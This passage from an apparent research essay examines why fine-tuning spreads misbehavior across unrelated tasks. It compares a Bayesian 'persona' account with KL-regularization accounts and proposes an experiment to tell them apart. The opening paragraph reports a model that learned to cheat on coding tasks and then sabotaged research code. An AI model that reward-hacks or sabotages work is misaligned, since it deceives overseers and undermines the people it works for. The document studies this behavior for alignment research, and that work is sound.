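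Researchers at Anthropic found similar effects in reinforcement learning. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also behaved badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging research code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of this wider misbehavior, even though the model cheated just as much. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) offers a general account in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

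This is a Bayesian account of fine-tuning, and regularization theorists currently have no comparable prediction. It differs from the account that the KL identity provides because its hypotheses are possible authors rather than responses, and its evidence is the training examples rather than a reward. It also doesn't require a KL penalty, since Betley and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

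An unknown author can link a coding question to a question about politics only if the prior makes the two answers dependent. If we knew that one answer was malicious, we should then expect the other to be malicious too. The RLHF penalty instead adds up a separate KL divergence for each prompt, which treats the answers as independent, so evidence about one answer doesn't change the probabilities for another. Deriving spillover from Bayes' rule would require conditioning a joint distribution over all the answers, which the standard objective doesn't contain.

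Spillover can also occur without the network updating a belief. The same parameters affect every prompt, so a general shift towards malicious text may be the easiest way for gradient descent to make flawed code more probable. Inoculation fits this explanation too, because an instruction to write flawed code already makes such code likely, which leaves training less to change. To favor the Bayesian explanation, an experiment would have to vary how strongly an example distinguishes between kinds of author while keeping its probability under the original model the same. If spillover followed the likelihood ratio, that would be good evidence of an update about the author.

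A shared belief should also lead to similar answers when a question is reworded. But *Mapping from Meaning* found that the Llama 2 chat model's answers depended more on phrasing than the base model's did. The paper suggests that post-training may have overfitted the model to particular wordings. Some of what fine-tuning teaches seems to spread across unrelated subjects, but not all of it carries over reliably from one phrasing to another.
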